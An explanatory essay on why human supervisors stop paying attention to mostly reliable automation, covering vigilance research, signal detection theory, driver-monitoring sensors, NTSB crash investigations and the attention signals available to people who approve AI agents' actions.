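# Enforcing human attention when people supervise mostly reliable AI systems

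## Why people stop watching systems that rarely fail

In human supervision of automation, a machine does a job while a person watches for faults and corrects them. The supervisor may be a driver, a paid operator, someone who approves the actions of an AI agent (a program built on a language model that runs commands, edits files or sends messages by itself), or a reviewer who checks what a model has written. In cars, the usual case is partial automation, which the standards body SAE International calls Level 2. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode...* (2026), the system steers and controls speed while the driver does everything else, including detecting hazards and system failures.

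Someone supervising a system that rarely fails has to look for something that almost never happens, and people do this badly. Designers therefore add rules to keep the supervisor attentive. A complete set of these rules is an enforcement scheme, which has four parts. The attention signal is the behaviour that the system treats as evidence of attention. A night watchman who turns a key at each station on the round provides such evidence, although the key proves only that the watchman walked past. The alert sequence is a fixed order of warnings that grow stronger while the person fails to respond, like a seat-belt reminder that starts as a lit icon and becomes an insistent chime. The reset rule is the condition that clears a warning or restarts the countdown to the next one. For example, when a video service pauses to ask whether anyone is still watching, a single button press resumes playback.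 The penalty is the consequence of repeated lapses, as when a cash machine keeps a card after three wrong PINs.

Whether such a scheme can work depends on why people stop watching, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the faint blips that marked German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, these observers missed more blips as a watch went on, though they were trained and plainly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

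Mackworth built what became known as the Clock Test. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one each second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Participants only had to report the double jumps. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* reports about 12 per half hour. By either count, at most one movement in a hundred called for a response. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them.

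Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. Later researchers have reproduced this result many times, and they call the decline in detection during a monotonous watching task the vigilance decrement. According to the National Academies chapter, the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, and at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes.

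The same experiments also tested possible remedies. According to Shalev, the half-hour break fully restored performance. In another condition, participants also waited for a telephone call encouraging them to try harder, which came after an hour. Waiting for the call lowered their detection overall, but detection rose sharply when it came. Other participants had a second display showing an aircraft that entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to expect more signals at that point, but the briefing made no difference.

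*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, summarises Mackworth's findings a little differently. It reports that a salient interruption, such as the telephone call, helped, as did feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The call was both an interruption and an exhortation, so we can't tell from the call alone which of the two worked. But the danger-zone briefing gave people a reason to look harder without breaking their routine, and it failed, which suggests that the interruption worked.

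### Hits, misses and the response criterion

Researchers use signal detection theory to identify what has changed in a person who misses signals, because a count of misses alone does not show this. The theory sorts a supervisor's decisions into four kinds. A hit is a real failure that the supervisor reports, and a miss is a real failure that goes unreported. A false alarm is a normal event that the supervisor reports as a failure, and a correct rejection is a normal event that the supervisor leaves alone. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of real failures reported, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of normal events reported.

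The theory assumes that every event leaves the watcher with some impression of wrongness. Faulty events leave stronger impressions on average, but the two sets of impressions form overlapping bell curves, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. The response criterion, *c*, is the strength of impression at which the person decides to speak up. If *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

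*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A positive *c* means a strict criterion. The person reports only when fairly sure, and so raises fewer false alarms and misses more failures. Suppose a supervisor begins a shift with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion. Performance can then get worse in several ways:

| State of the supervisor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Measured *d′* | Measured *c* |
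|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 50% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lower sensitivity | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Not looking half of the time | 42% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A supervisor who looks only half the time still judges as well as ever when looking, but the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion even though neither has changed. Klein and Feltmate warn about this confusion, which has affected a dispute that began in 1963. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor attributed it to falling sensitivity. Most of the evidence up to the late 1970s favoured the criterion. See and colleagues then pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies dated 1980 to 1992 and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority. The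 drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last, scaled by the variability of the scores, had an average of 0.73 and a median of 0.55.

Newer work has weakened the evidence that sensitivity declines during a watch. Thomson and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that people in many modern vigilance tasks raise almost no false alarms. When they become stricter about what they report, only their hits can fall much, and the calculation then shows a loss of sensitivity that may not exist. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a method that separates out lapses of attention and found evidence of lapses, a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. Other researchers applied the method to a larger set of data and found that the apparent loss of sensitivity was due to lapses. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that only lapses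 and a stricter criterion hold up across studies. Klein and Feltmate think it too early to rule out sensitivity loss altogether, but the evidence now suggests that people late in a watch can mostly still tell a failure from a normal event, and that they miss failures because they are attending to something else or hesitate to report them.

### Complacency in front of a reliable machine

Mackworth's participants had no machine to rely on. Automation brings two further problems, which are easy to confuse. Automation complacency is checking automation too little because it has been reliable so far. For example, a driver might stop checking the automated steering because it has worked for a month. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation over one's own judgement or other evidence. For example, a doctor might notice a shadow on a scan but dismiss it because the software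 marked the scan as clear.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tried to produce complacency in the laboratory. They gave 24 adults three tasks to do at once on a simulated flight display. Participants manually kept a target centred with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level. They also watched four gauges for pointers that shifted off centre. A computer corrected most of these faults, but when it missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice and press a key. Each 10-minute block contained 16 faults, and each participant completed four 30-minute sessions.

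For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 percent) for half of the group, and 9 of the 16 (56.25 percent) for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every 10 minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 that followed. After the fourth block, people in the alternating group were catching more than 80 percent of the faults the computer missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. In the journal account of this work, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report that the difference began at about 20 minutes. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last two blocks, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

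Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People who had seven faults to catch in every block did no better than people who had two. The researchers had drawn on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and each later use that goes the same way strengthens that view. People are less likely to form such a fixed view of a computer whose performance keeps changing.

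The 1993 paper also included a condition in which participants had only the gauges to monitor. They detected faults very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So complacency, at least of this kind, occurred only when people had other tasks. The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, although they also said that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. Both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the gap between them, but they may help explain why the constant group detected so few faults. The automation in the study, which missed two faults every 10 minutes, was also far less reliable than a car that needs a person to intervene once in thousands of miles. The researchers thought complacency could still do damage at a reliability of 99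 percent or more, but they did not test this.

### Depletion, boredom or choice

One family of theories treats attention as a supply that watching uses up. On this view, monitoring is hard work even when it looks idle, and rest should restore performance. A warning should produce a short recovery at best, because it does not replenish the supply, and a penalty should achieve little with someone whose attention is used up. Mackworth's half-hour break fits this account, and so does the finding that performance declines more steeply when events arrive faster. The account does not fit the speed of some other recoveries well. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, H. M. Jenkins interrupted watchers for 30 seconds every five minutes, and the decline shrank markedly even though 30 seconds allows little rest.

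Jenkins's result makes more sense if the trouble is too little stimulation. People with nothing to respond to start thinking about something else, often without noticing. Anything that interrupts the monotony should help, including warnings, at least until they become monotonous themselves. Breaks from the task should work because they are a change, so short ones should help nearly as much as long ones. Penalties should have little direct effect, since a person whose mind has wandered is not weighing consequences. But boredom cannot be the whole explanation either. In the 1993 experiment, monitoring only the gauges was surely the dullest version of the task, yet people did it very well. Giving people more to watch has had mixed results. The National Academies chapter describes studies by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline,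 although they missed many signals throughout. When Jerison had people watch three displays, however, the decline began with the first signal.

A different view is that people decide, more or less reasonably, to put their effort elsewhere. Jerison and Pickett wrote in 1963 about observers' decisions whether to attend to a display. Hemmerich and colleagues note that people may disengage from a long watch with little immediate reward unless they still value the task enough. Related evidence concerns the response criterion, or how readily people report a signal. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies suggests that people begin a watch by overestimating how often signals will come, report too many, and then cut their reports to match the true rate. (Something similar may contribute to the prevalence effect, the rise in missed targets when targets are rare.) If inattention is a choice,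 penalties should work, provided they are likely enough to change that choice. Warnings should work mainly as notice that a penalty is coming. Breaks should help least, because a rest doesn't change what people gain or lose by attending.

The idea that people choose to look less is also hard to reconcile with some of the evidence. The wartime radar observers had strong reasons to keep looking and still missed submarines. Mackworth's danger-zone briefing gave people grounds to expect more signals, but they detected no more. In the 1992 experiment, the constant group tracked its target and managed its fuel no better than the variable group, so any effort its members saved on the gauges did not measurably improve their other work. Klein and Feltmate find some truth in each explanation and think that several often operate together, in proportions that depend on the setting. A designer who relies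 only on warnings, or only on penalties, is in effect assuming that one explanation is enough.

### What a rare failure costs to catch

In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues quote a definition of complacency that NASA incident coders used: "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The word "unjustified" is hard to apply when a system is right nearly every time, because it is then reasonable to assume that the system is right this time.

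Suppose an AI agent proposes a stream of actions, one in 5,000 is harmful, and checking each one properly takes 10 seconds. A supervisor who catches every harmful action will need an average of about 14 hours of checking to find each one. A supervisor who catches only half of them will need about 28 hours. An eight-hour day has room for 2,880 checks, and there is about a 56 percent chance that none of those actions is harmful. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it is therefore right 99.98 percent of the time and makes no mistakes on most days.

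False alarms make careful checking even less rewarding. A supervisor with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion would raise about 940 false alarms for every harmful action caught. The stricter criterion in the table would reduce this to about 230, but the supervisor would then miss half of the harmful actions.

At $36 an hour, a 10-second check costs 10 cents, so the 5,000 checks needed to catch one harmful action cost $500. If a harmful action does more than $500 of damage, checking every action is worth the money for the organisation as a whole, and a deleted customer database or a serious crash costs far more. But supervisors rarely bear the whole loss. A supervisor who would personally bear 1 percent of it, and who would give up 10 cents to avoid the tedium of each check, breaks even only when the damage reaches $50,000. Below that figure, skipping the check is sensible for the individual.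 If 1,000 such supervisors each handle a full day's 2,880 actions, they receive about 576 harmful actions a day between them, and most of the supervisors see nothing go wrong.

The same calculation helps to explain approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval prompts. It also shows the purpose of a penalty, which is to give people an immediate reason to pay attention, even on days with no harmful action. Enforcement isn't worthwhile where a harmful action costs less than $500, because it would compel people to waste time checking every action.

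### Drift and misuse

Some supervisors mean to watch, but their attention drifts. Others misuse the system by deciding to answer messages, sleep or do other work while it runs, and some of them trick the sensor that is supposed to catch them. Drift and misuse can look identical from outside, and real cases mix them. The NTSB's 2026 investigation covered one Ford driver distracted by the car's own infotainment screen and another who was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone.

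Alerts suit supervisors whose attention drifts, because they meant to keep watching and only need a reminder. A driver who has chosen to do something else can use the same alerts to time how long they can safely ignore the road before glancing back, and more regular alerts make this easier. Rest breaks help a tired supervisor but won't stop one who would rather be texting.

Penalties can deter someone who is deciding whether to look away, but a person whose attention drifts makes no such decision at the time. For that person, the threat has to work earlier, by persuading a driver to put the phone out of reach or a reviewer to stop when tired. Penalties may also give an honest supervisor a reason to hide fatigue. Over time, drift can become misuse, because a driver who drifts for a month without harm learns that looking away has few consequences and may start doing it on purpose.

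## What a system can measure as attention

Drift and misuse look alike from outside because no sensor measures attention directly. A car can measure the force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's eyes, and an approval screen can record a click, but a person can produce any of these signals without paying attention. Designers therefore have to guess from them whether the person is following events.

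A system that judges supervisors can therefore make the same two kinds of error as the supervisors. A missed lapse occurs when an inattentive person passes, and a false accusation occurs when an attentive person fails. Let *m* be the share of inattentive moments the system misses, and *f* the share of attentive moments it treats as lapses. Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, as with a person's response criterion. A car that warns after two seconds of looking away, instead of five, will catch more drivers reading messages but also interrupt more drivers checking a side road.

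Since most drivers are attentive most of the time, even a small *f* produces many false warnings. Suppose a car makes 1,000 checks on a driver who is inattentive at 50 of them, and that *m* is 10 percent and *f* is 5 percent. The car gives 45 correct warnings and about 48 false ones. A driver who finds that about half the warnings are false has good reason to ignore them or look for a way to silence them.

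### Hands on the wheel

Early partial automation measured attention mostly by steering force. A sensor in the steering system detects any force the driver adds to the automation's own steering. In the hands-required mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without such force, according to the NTSB. But a hand hanging from the rim produces force even while the driver reads a phone. So does a weight attached to the wheel, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, now tests whether that trick works. Drivers with a light grip can get false warnings. On a straight road, a driver who agrees with the automation's steering has no reason to turn the wheel, and can get a warning with both hands on it.

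Touch sensors can mostly detect a hand that rests on the steering wheel without exerting force. Electrodes in the rim pick up the small electrical change when skin comes near, though thick gloves can prevent this. Touch sensing still misses lapses in attention, because a driver can rest one hand on the rim and text with the other.

Railways have long required a more deliberate act. Many train cabs have a device that prompts the driver at intervals to press a button or pedal, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. This detects a driver who has collapsed. But pressing can become a habit that needs almost no thought, and a driver who is busy with a signal ahead may press late despite paying full attention. Some devices reduce these false alarms by counting any use of the controls as a press.

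### Williston and Mountain View

Two fatal Tesla crashes are evidence against using steering force to measure attention. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned across the path of a Model S running Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the car passed under the trailer. The NTSB's 2017 report attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car registered force on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

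Taken alone, that figure mainly shows how lenient the scheme was, since the car let the driver continue even though steering force was absent for almost 99 percent of the time. The investigators also considered steering force a poor measure of engagement even when it is present, because driving is a visual task and a person can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

The second crash supports that objection better. On 23 March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot drifted out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a crash attenuator, the cushion in front of a concrete barrier, at about 71 mph. The driver died. The NTSB found that he had been playing a game on his phone while Autopilot was engaged. The car detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds, but not for the final six. Nobody knows how many of those 34 seconds he spent looking at the phone, but a rule based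 on steering force counts them all as attention.

After Williston, the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop a more effective way of sensing how engaged a driver is (recommendation H-17-42), and it repeated the request after Mountain View. In its 2026 report, the NTSB still lists the recommendation as open for all six, with five responses rated acceptable and one unacceptable. Ford was not among the six because it did not sell partial automation at the time. When it later did, it fitted those cars with both a camera and a steering-force sensor.

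### Head, eyes and eyelids

A driver monitoring camera typically lights the face with infrared so that it works at night, and software estimates which way the head and eyes point. Head direction is easier to measure than eye direction, but it is a coarser measure. A driver can look down at a phone without lowering their head, and a driver who turns to check a blind spot appears distracted.

Eye tracking is more direct. On the Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera sits on top of the steering column, and the software assigns each gaze to a zone such as the windshield, the infotainment screen, a side window or the footwell. It counts only looking at the windshield zone as attention, and treats more than five seconds of continuous gaze elsewhere as distraction. A driver can therefore get a warning for watching a truck merge from the right for too long.

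Closed-eye detection uses the same kind of camera to measure how far the eyelids cover the pupils, and for how long. One common measure is the share of a minute during which the lids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. It can miss a drowsy person who stares with open eyes, or wrongly flag someone who has narrow eyes or is squinting into low sun. The NTSB notes that Ford's camera was designed to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from variability in steering, but it works only when the driver is steering rather than the automation.

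Designers can combine signals, and the result depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose two signals each have *m* = 20 percent and *f* = 5 percent, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Missed lapses | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| One signal alone | 20% | 5% |
| The driver must give both signals | *m*² = 4% | 1 − (1 − *f*)² = 9.75% |
| Either signal is enough | 1 − (1 − *m*)² = 36% | *f*² = 0.25% |

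Requiring both signals sharply reduces missed lapses but nearly doubles the false accusations. Accepting either signal has the opposite effect, and a driver then needs to fool only the weaker sensor. The assumption that the signals are independent also fails when misuse is deliberate, because someone trying to fool the camera will probably fool the wheel sensor too.

### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia in hands-free BlueCruise mode. A long-term work zone had reduced the speed limit from 55 mph to 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the roadside barriers. The Ford then struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius, and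 both cars struck a passing Toyota Corolla. The crash killed two men, the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

Neither the Ford's driver nor its automation braked or steered. The NTSB found that the car's radar and camera detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and the emergency braking system never requested braking. Avoiding the crash therefore depended on the driver. The monitoring system had warned her 26 seconds before impact, after she had looked away from the road for at least five seconds, and it recorded her eyes back on the road three seconds later. Throughout the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence.

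An image from the same camera two seconds before impact shows her upright, with both eyes open and her forearms on the wheel. Her left hand holds a dark rectangular object, barely in the frame, with the thumb wrapped around it. The investigators concluded it was probably a phone. The phone records show a five-second outgoing call nine minutes earlier, but no call or text at the time of the crash. The police could not download the phone's data, so nobody can say whether she was using an app.

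The evidence of drinking is stronger. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, based on a hospital sample taken about three and a half hours later. Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. A second blood sample contained THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, but no one recorded when it was taken, so it is weak evidence of her condition while driving.

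Her speed also left less time to react. The road's curve and crest allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, about five seconds at 71 mph and nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. The Genesis may have blocked part of that view, and the car's data do not show when it moved aside. The investigators judged that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it. They found that the probable cause was both alcohol impairment, perhaps made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone. They attributed the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of the automation. The contributing factors they listed include her speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its own speed-limiting system.

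With that much alcohol in her blood, the driver might have hit the Elantra even while looking straight at it, so the crash does not prove that a blind spot in the camera's view killed two people. But the system failed either way. It got the direction of her gaze wrong if she was looking at a phone, and if she was looking at the road, it tracked her gaze correctly but wrongly classified her as attentive.

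### A phone above the steering wheel

To find out whether the camera system could have recorded a look at a phone as a look at the road, the NTSB seated a volunteer in another Mach-E and adjusted the seat, steering column and arm position to match the image from the crash. Investigators placed two markers low on the windshield, two just below it and one on top of the steering wheel. The volunteer looked at each marker, and the investigators noted which zone the system assigned. They ran the test with no phone, with a phone held upright above the wheel and with a phone held sideways.

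When the volunteer looked at the phone, whichever way he held it, the system recorded a gaze at the windshield. Without the phone, the system correctly assigned a gaze at the top of the steering wheel to the instruments. It also handled the markers below the windshield correctly, except that its reading for one of them flickered between the two zones when the phone was sideways, which forced the volunteer to move his head. So the tracker measured direction fairly well but was weak at measuring distance. The phone lay on the same line of sight as the road, and the camera, which faces the driver from the steering column, had no view of anything held between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

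The test used one volunteer in one model of car, but it did not need a large sample because the camera's position causes the error. Other designs can avoid it. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, already expects cars to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel. The NTSB asked Ford to make its new cars distinguish real glances at the road from attention to objects between the driver and the road.

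### Eyes on the obstacle

Even a camera that tracked gaze perfectly could not establish that a driver would act in time, because drivers can look at a hazard and may still fail to avoid it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed very reliably. After about 30 minutes, a vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, and reminders kept eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it.

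The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object and expected the car to deal with it. A test track may make people unusually trusting, since they can assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm, and a garbage bag is not much of a threat. With 76 drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 percent, but even 19 percent is far too high for a rule that treats eyes on the road as proof of supervision.

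Such expectations are common among owners. The NTSB cites a survey in which 12 to 52 percent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving. It also describes a laboratory study in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. They missed 57 percent of the sudden, obvious hazards. In an earlier study where half the scenes contained hazards, people could detect them in less than half a second of viewing. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that people detect hazards less reliably from a glance when they don't expect any.

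Gaze is therefore better evidence of inattention than of attention. If a driver looks at the footwell for five seconds, there is good reason to think that nobody is supervising the car, but looking at the windshield for that long shows only that the driver had a chance to see a hazard. A system can fairly use gaze to warn drivers who look away, but gaze is much weaker evidence that the other drivers are ready to take over.

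### Tesla drivers asleep on video

In September 2026 US Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois raised a simpler failure, in which the driver's eyes are closed. He wrote to the Transportation Secretary about an NBC News investigation into Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that still requires supervision. According to the Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), NBC had found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, adds that California had issued 13 citations to drivers, and that one owner told NBC he sleeps while the system runs and that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

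Tesla's cars track eyes, head movement and steering input, so a sleeping driver ought to fail several checks at once, but owners have found simple ways around them. Popa lists sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of the owner propped in front of the lens, and Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* describes a folded banknote draped over the camera. Resting the hands on the wheel is enough to pass the steering check, according to *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026). Some drivers seem to get by without even touching the wheel. In November 2026, police in Ottawa stopped a Model Y whose driver, an officer reported, had closed eyes and no hands on the wheel.

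If the videos are genuine, driver monitoring does sometimes miss lapses, but we can't estimate how often from 43 videos. Nobody knows how many Tesla drivers fall asleep and wake to an alarm, because those drivers have less reason to post a video. Some clips may be staged, since people also film themselves misusing the system to get attention online. A short clip may also end before a warning sounds. Viewers can't always identify which system was running. Carscoops, a car news site, could not tell whether a Model X in one such video was using FSD or the older Autopilot.

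The letter also describes a case where detection apparently worked. After a 2025 software update, some Teslas reportedly began showing the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". The message encouraged tired drivers to switch on a system that needs an alert supervisor. Better sensors would not fix this, because the problem is how the designers chose to respond to drowsiness.

Krishnamoorthi asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, whether it had tested Tesla's camera against obstructions, sunglasses and hats, and requested an answer by 30 September. Tesla, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), and no reply to the letter appears to have become public since. NHTSA has an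 open investigation into about 3.2 million Teslas with FSD, but it concerns how the system handles poor visibility on the road, not whether the car can detect that its driver is asleep.

### Signals from a desk

People who approve an AI agent's actions or review a model's writing usually have no camera on them and no wheel to hold. The software can record what they do on the screen. A useful test of each signal is whether someone could produce it without reading the material:

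| Signal | How to produce it without reading | Attentive person it would accuse |
|---|---|---|
| Click on "approve" | Click as soon as the button appears | Someone still thinking when a time limit expires |
| Viewing time | Leave the page open and do something else | An expert who spots the problem quickly |
| Scrolling to the end | Flick to the bottom of the page | Someone who finds a fatal error in the first paragraph and stops |
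| Written reason | Paste a stock phrase, or ask a language model for one | Someone who judges well but writes badly or briefly |

All of these signals fail the test, though some take more effort to fake. A click is the weakest because it is also what finishes the task. A supervisor who wants to get through a queue will click whether or not they have read anything, so the click records their decision but gives almost no evidence of how they reached it.

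A minimum viewing time slows careless reviewers down but doesn't make them more careful. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word document takes 96 seconds to read. If the minimum is 96 seconds, a reviewer who opens the document and spends that time answering a message passes, while a specialist who finds the error in 40 seconds has to wait or gets flagged. Very short viewing times are more informative, because someone who approves the document after two seconds has almost certainly not read it.

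Written reasons used to be the hardest sign of attention to fake, because a supervisor had to look at some of the material to give a specific reason. A system can require more than a stock phrase by asking, for example, which file an agent wants to delete and why deleting it is safe. But the supervisor can find the file name with a quick search, and a language model can now write a specific, plausible justification in seconds from the text the supervisor was supposed to read.

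## Escalating alerts and the ratings that judge them

When a car's sensors register a lapse in attention, most partial automation uses a sequence of alerts to get the driver's attention back. Designers must decide how long to wait before the first alert, how many senses each alert addresses, how much time passes between steps, and what the car finally does if the driver never responds. A slow, gentle start makes false alarms less annoying and is less likely to startle the driver into swerving or braking hard, but it also leaves an inattentive driver undisturbed for longer.

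### Autopilot's four phases

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, documented the alert sequence in Teslas running Autopilot software from 2021 and 2022. At that time Autopilot judged attention by steering force and did not use the cabin camera to monitor drivers. The researchers labelled the phases A1 to A4 and timed them in the sequences that went beyond A1:

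| Phase | What the driver sees | What the driver hears | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Small icon of grey hands on a wheel, an instruction to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | Nothing | 13.2 seconds on average, 15.3 at most |
| A2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | 3.0 seconds on average, 10.2 at most |
| A3 | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | 8.9 seconds on average for A3 and A4 together, 19.8 at most |
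| A4 | Large red hands and a notice that automated steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive | A continuous tone, while the car slows down | (included above) |

A4 ends by locking the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The table gives no delay before A1 because the delay varied with the road and the driver's behaviour, under rules that Tesla does not publish. The later steps varied too, and three sequences went straight from A1 to A4.

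A1 is only visual and appears on a touchscreen beside the steering wheel, so a driver looking at a phone in their lap can easily miss it for 15 seconds. Drivers who notice it have to look away from the road to read it. In sequences that ended at A1, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77 percent before the alert to 56 percent during it, while the share spent looking at the screen rose from 12 to 32 percent. A tone or a vibration would not require drivers to look away from the road, and the researchers cite earlier work showing that people are more likely to respond when an alert uses several senses at once.

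### A month with 14 new users

For the study, researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, then used the car as their own for a month. Cameras recorded the driver, the screen and the road ahead. Annotators went through the video frame by frame from 10 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it, noting where the drivers looked, where their hands were and what else they were doing.

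The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. All but 72 of the sequences, or 98 percent, ended at A1, after three seconds on average. Most drivers cleared the alert by nudging the steering wheel by hand. In 14 percent of cases they turned a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which Autopilot also accepted, and in 3 percent they moved the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

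| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts ending at A1, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (total) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The rates are statistical estimates that account for differences between drivers. From the first week to the fourth, alerts ending at A1 became 26 percent more frequent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 38 percent. Escalated alerts became 64 percent less frequent, but the interval is much wider, from 23 to 83 percent, because there were only 72 such alerts.

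Around alerts that ended at A1, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel also rose, by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. The share spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. After an alert ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

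Mueller and colleagues write that people learned to respond more quickly, but their evidence for this is mixed. Alerts ending at A1 became about 0.4 seconds shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back in both week 1 and week 4. Drivers may instead have learned which movement the sensor would register.

In 52 percent of the alerts that ended at A1 and had usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Many of these were probably false alarms caused by a light grip. The share of alerts with a hand already on the wheel fell from 80 percent in week 1 to 43 percent in week 4. Combined with the weekly rates, those shares imply that alerts to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to about 140 per 1,000 miles, while alerts to drivers with no hands on it rose from about 50 to about 190. These estimates are rough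 because nearly a fifth of the alerts had no usable video of the hands. But they suggest that the 26 percent rise understates how much the drivers changed, since a fall in false alarms hid part of the growth in hands-off driving.

### Sixteen lockouts

Four of the 14 drivers ignored the alerts long enough to lose Autopilot for the rest of a trip. One did so 12 times, another twice, and the other two once each. The researchers had expected few lockouts, if any.

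In five of those 16 trips, the driver tried to switch Autopilot back on. Two attempts came two seconds after the lockout, and the others came about two to five minutes after it. The quick attempts may mean that the driver had not seen or understood the notice. The researchers note that many owners misunderstand lockouts, including owners whose cars have them. The later attempts suggest that the car slowing down had not deterred these drivers from using Autopilot, and without the lockout they could have switched it back on immediately.

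Hands were visible in nine of the 16 sequences, and in eight of those the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first alert began. So these lockouts did not mostly begin with drivers taking both hands off to do something else. The drivers may have thought they were already doing what the car asked, or may not have noticed the alert. Either way, they did not respond to a sequence that ended in a continuous tone, which is some evidence that they were not paying much attention.

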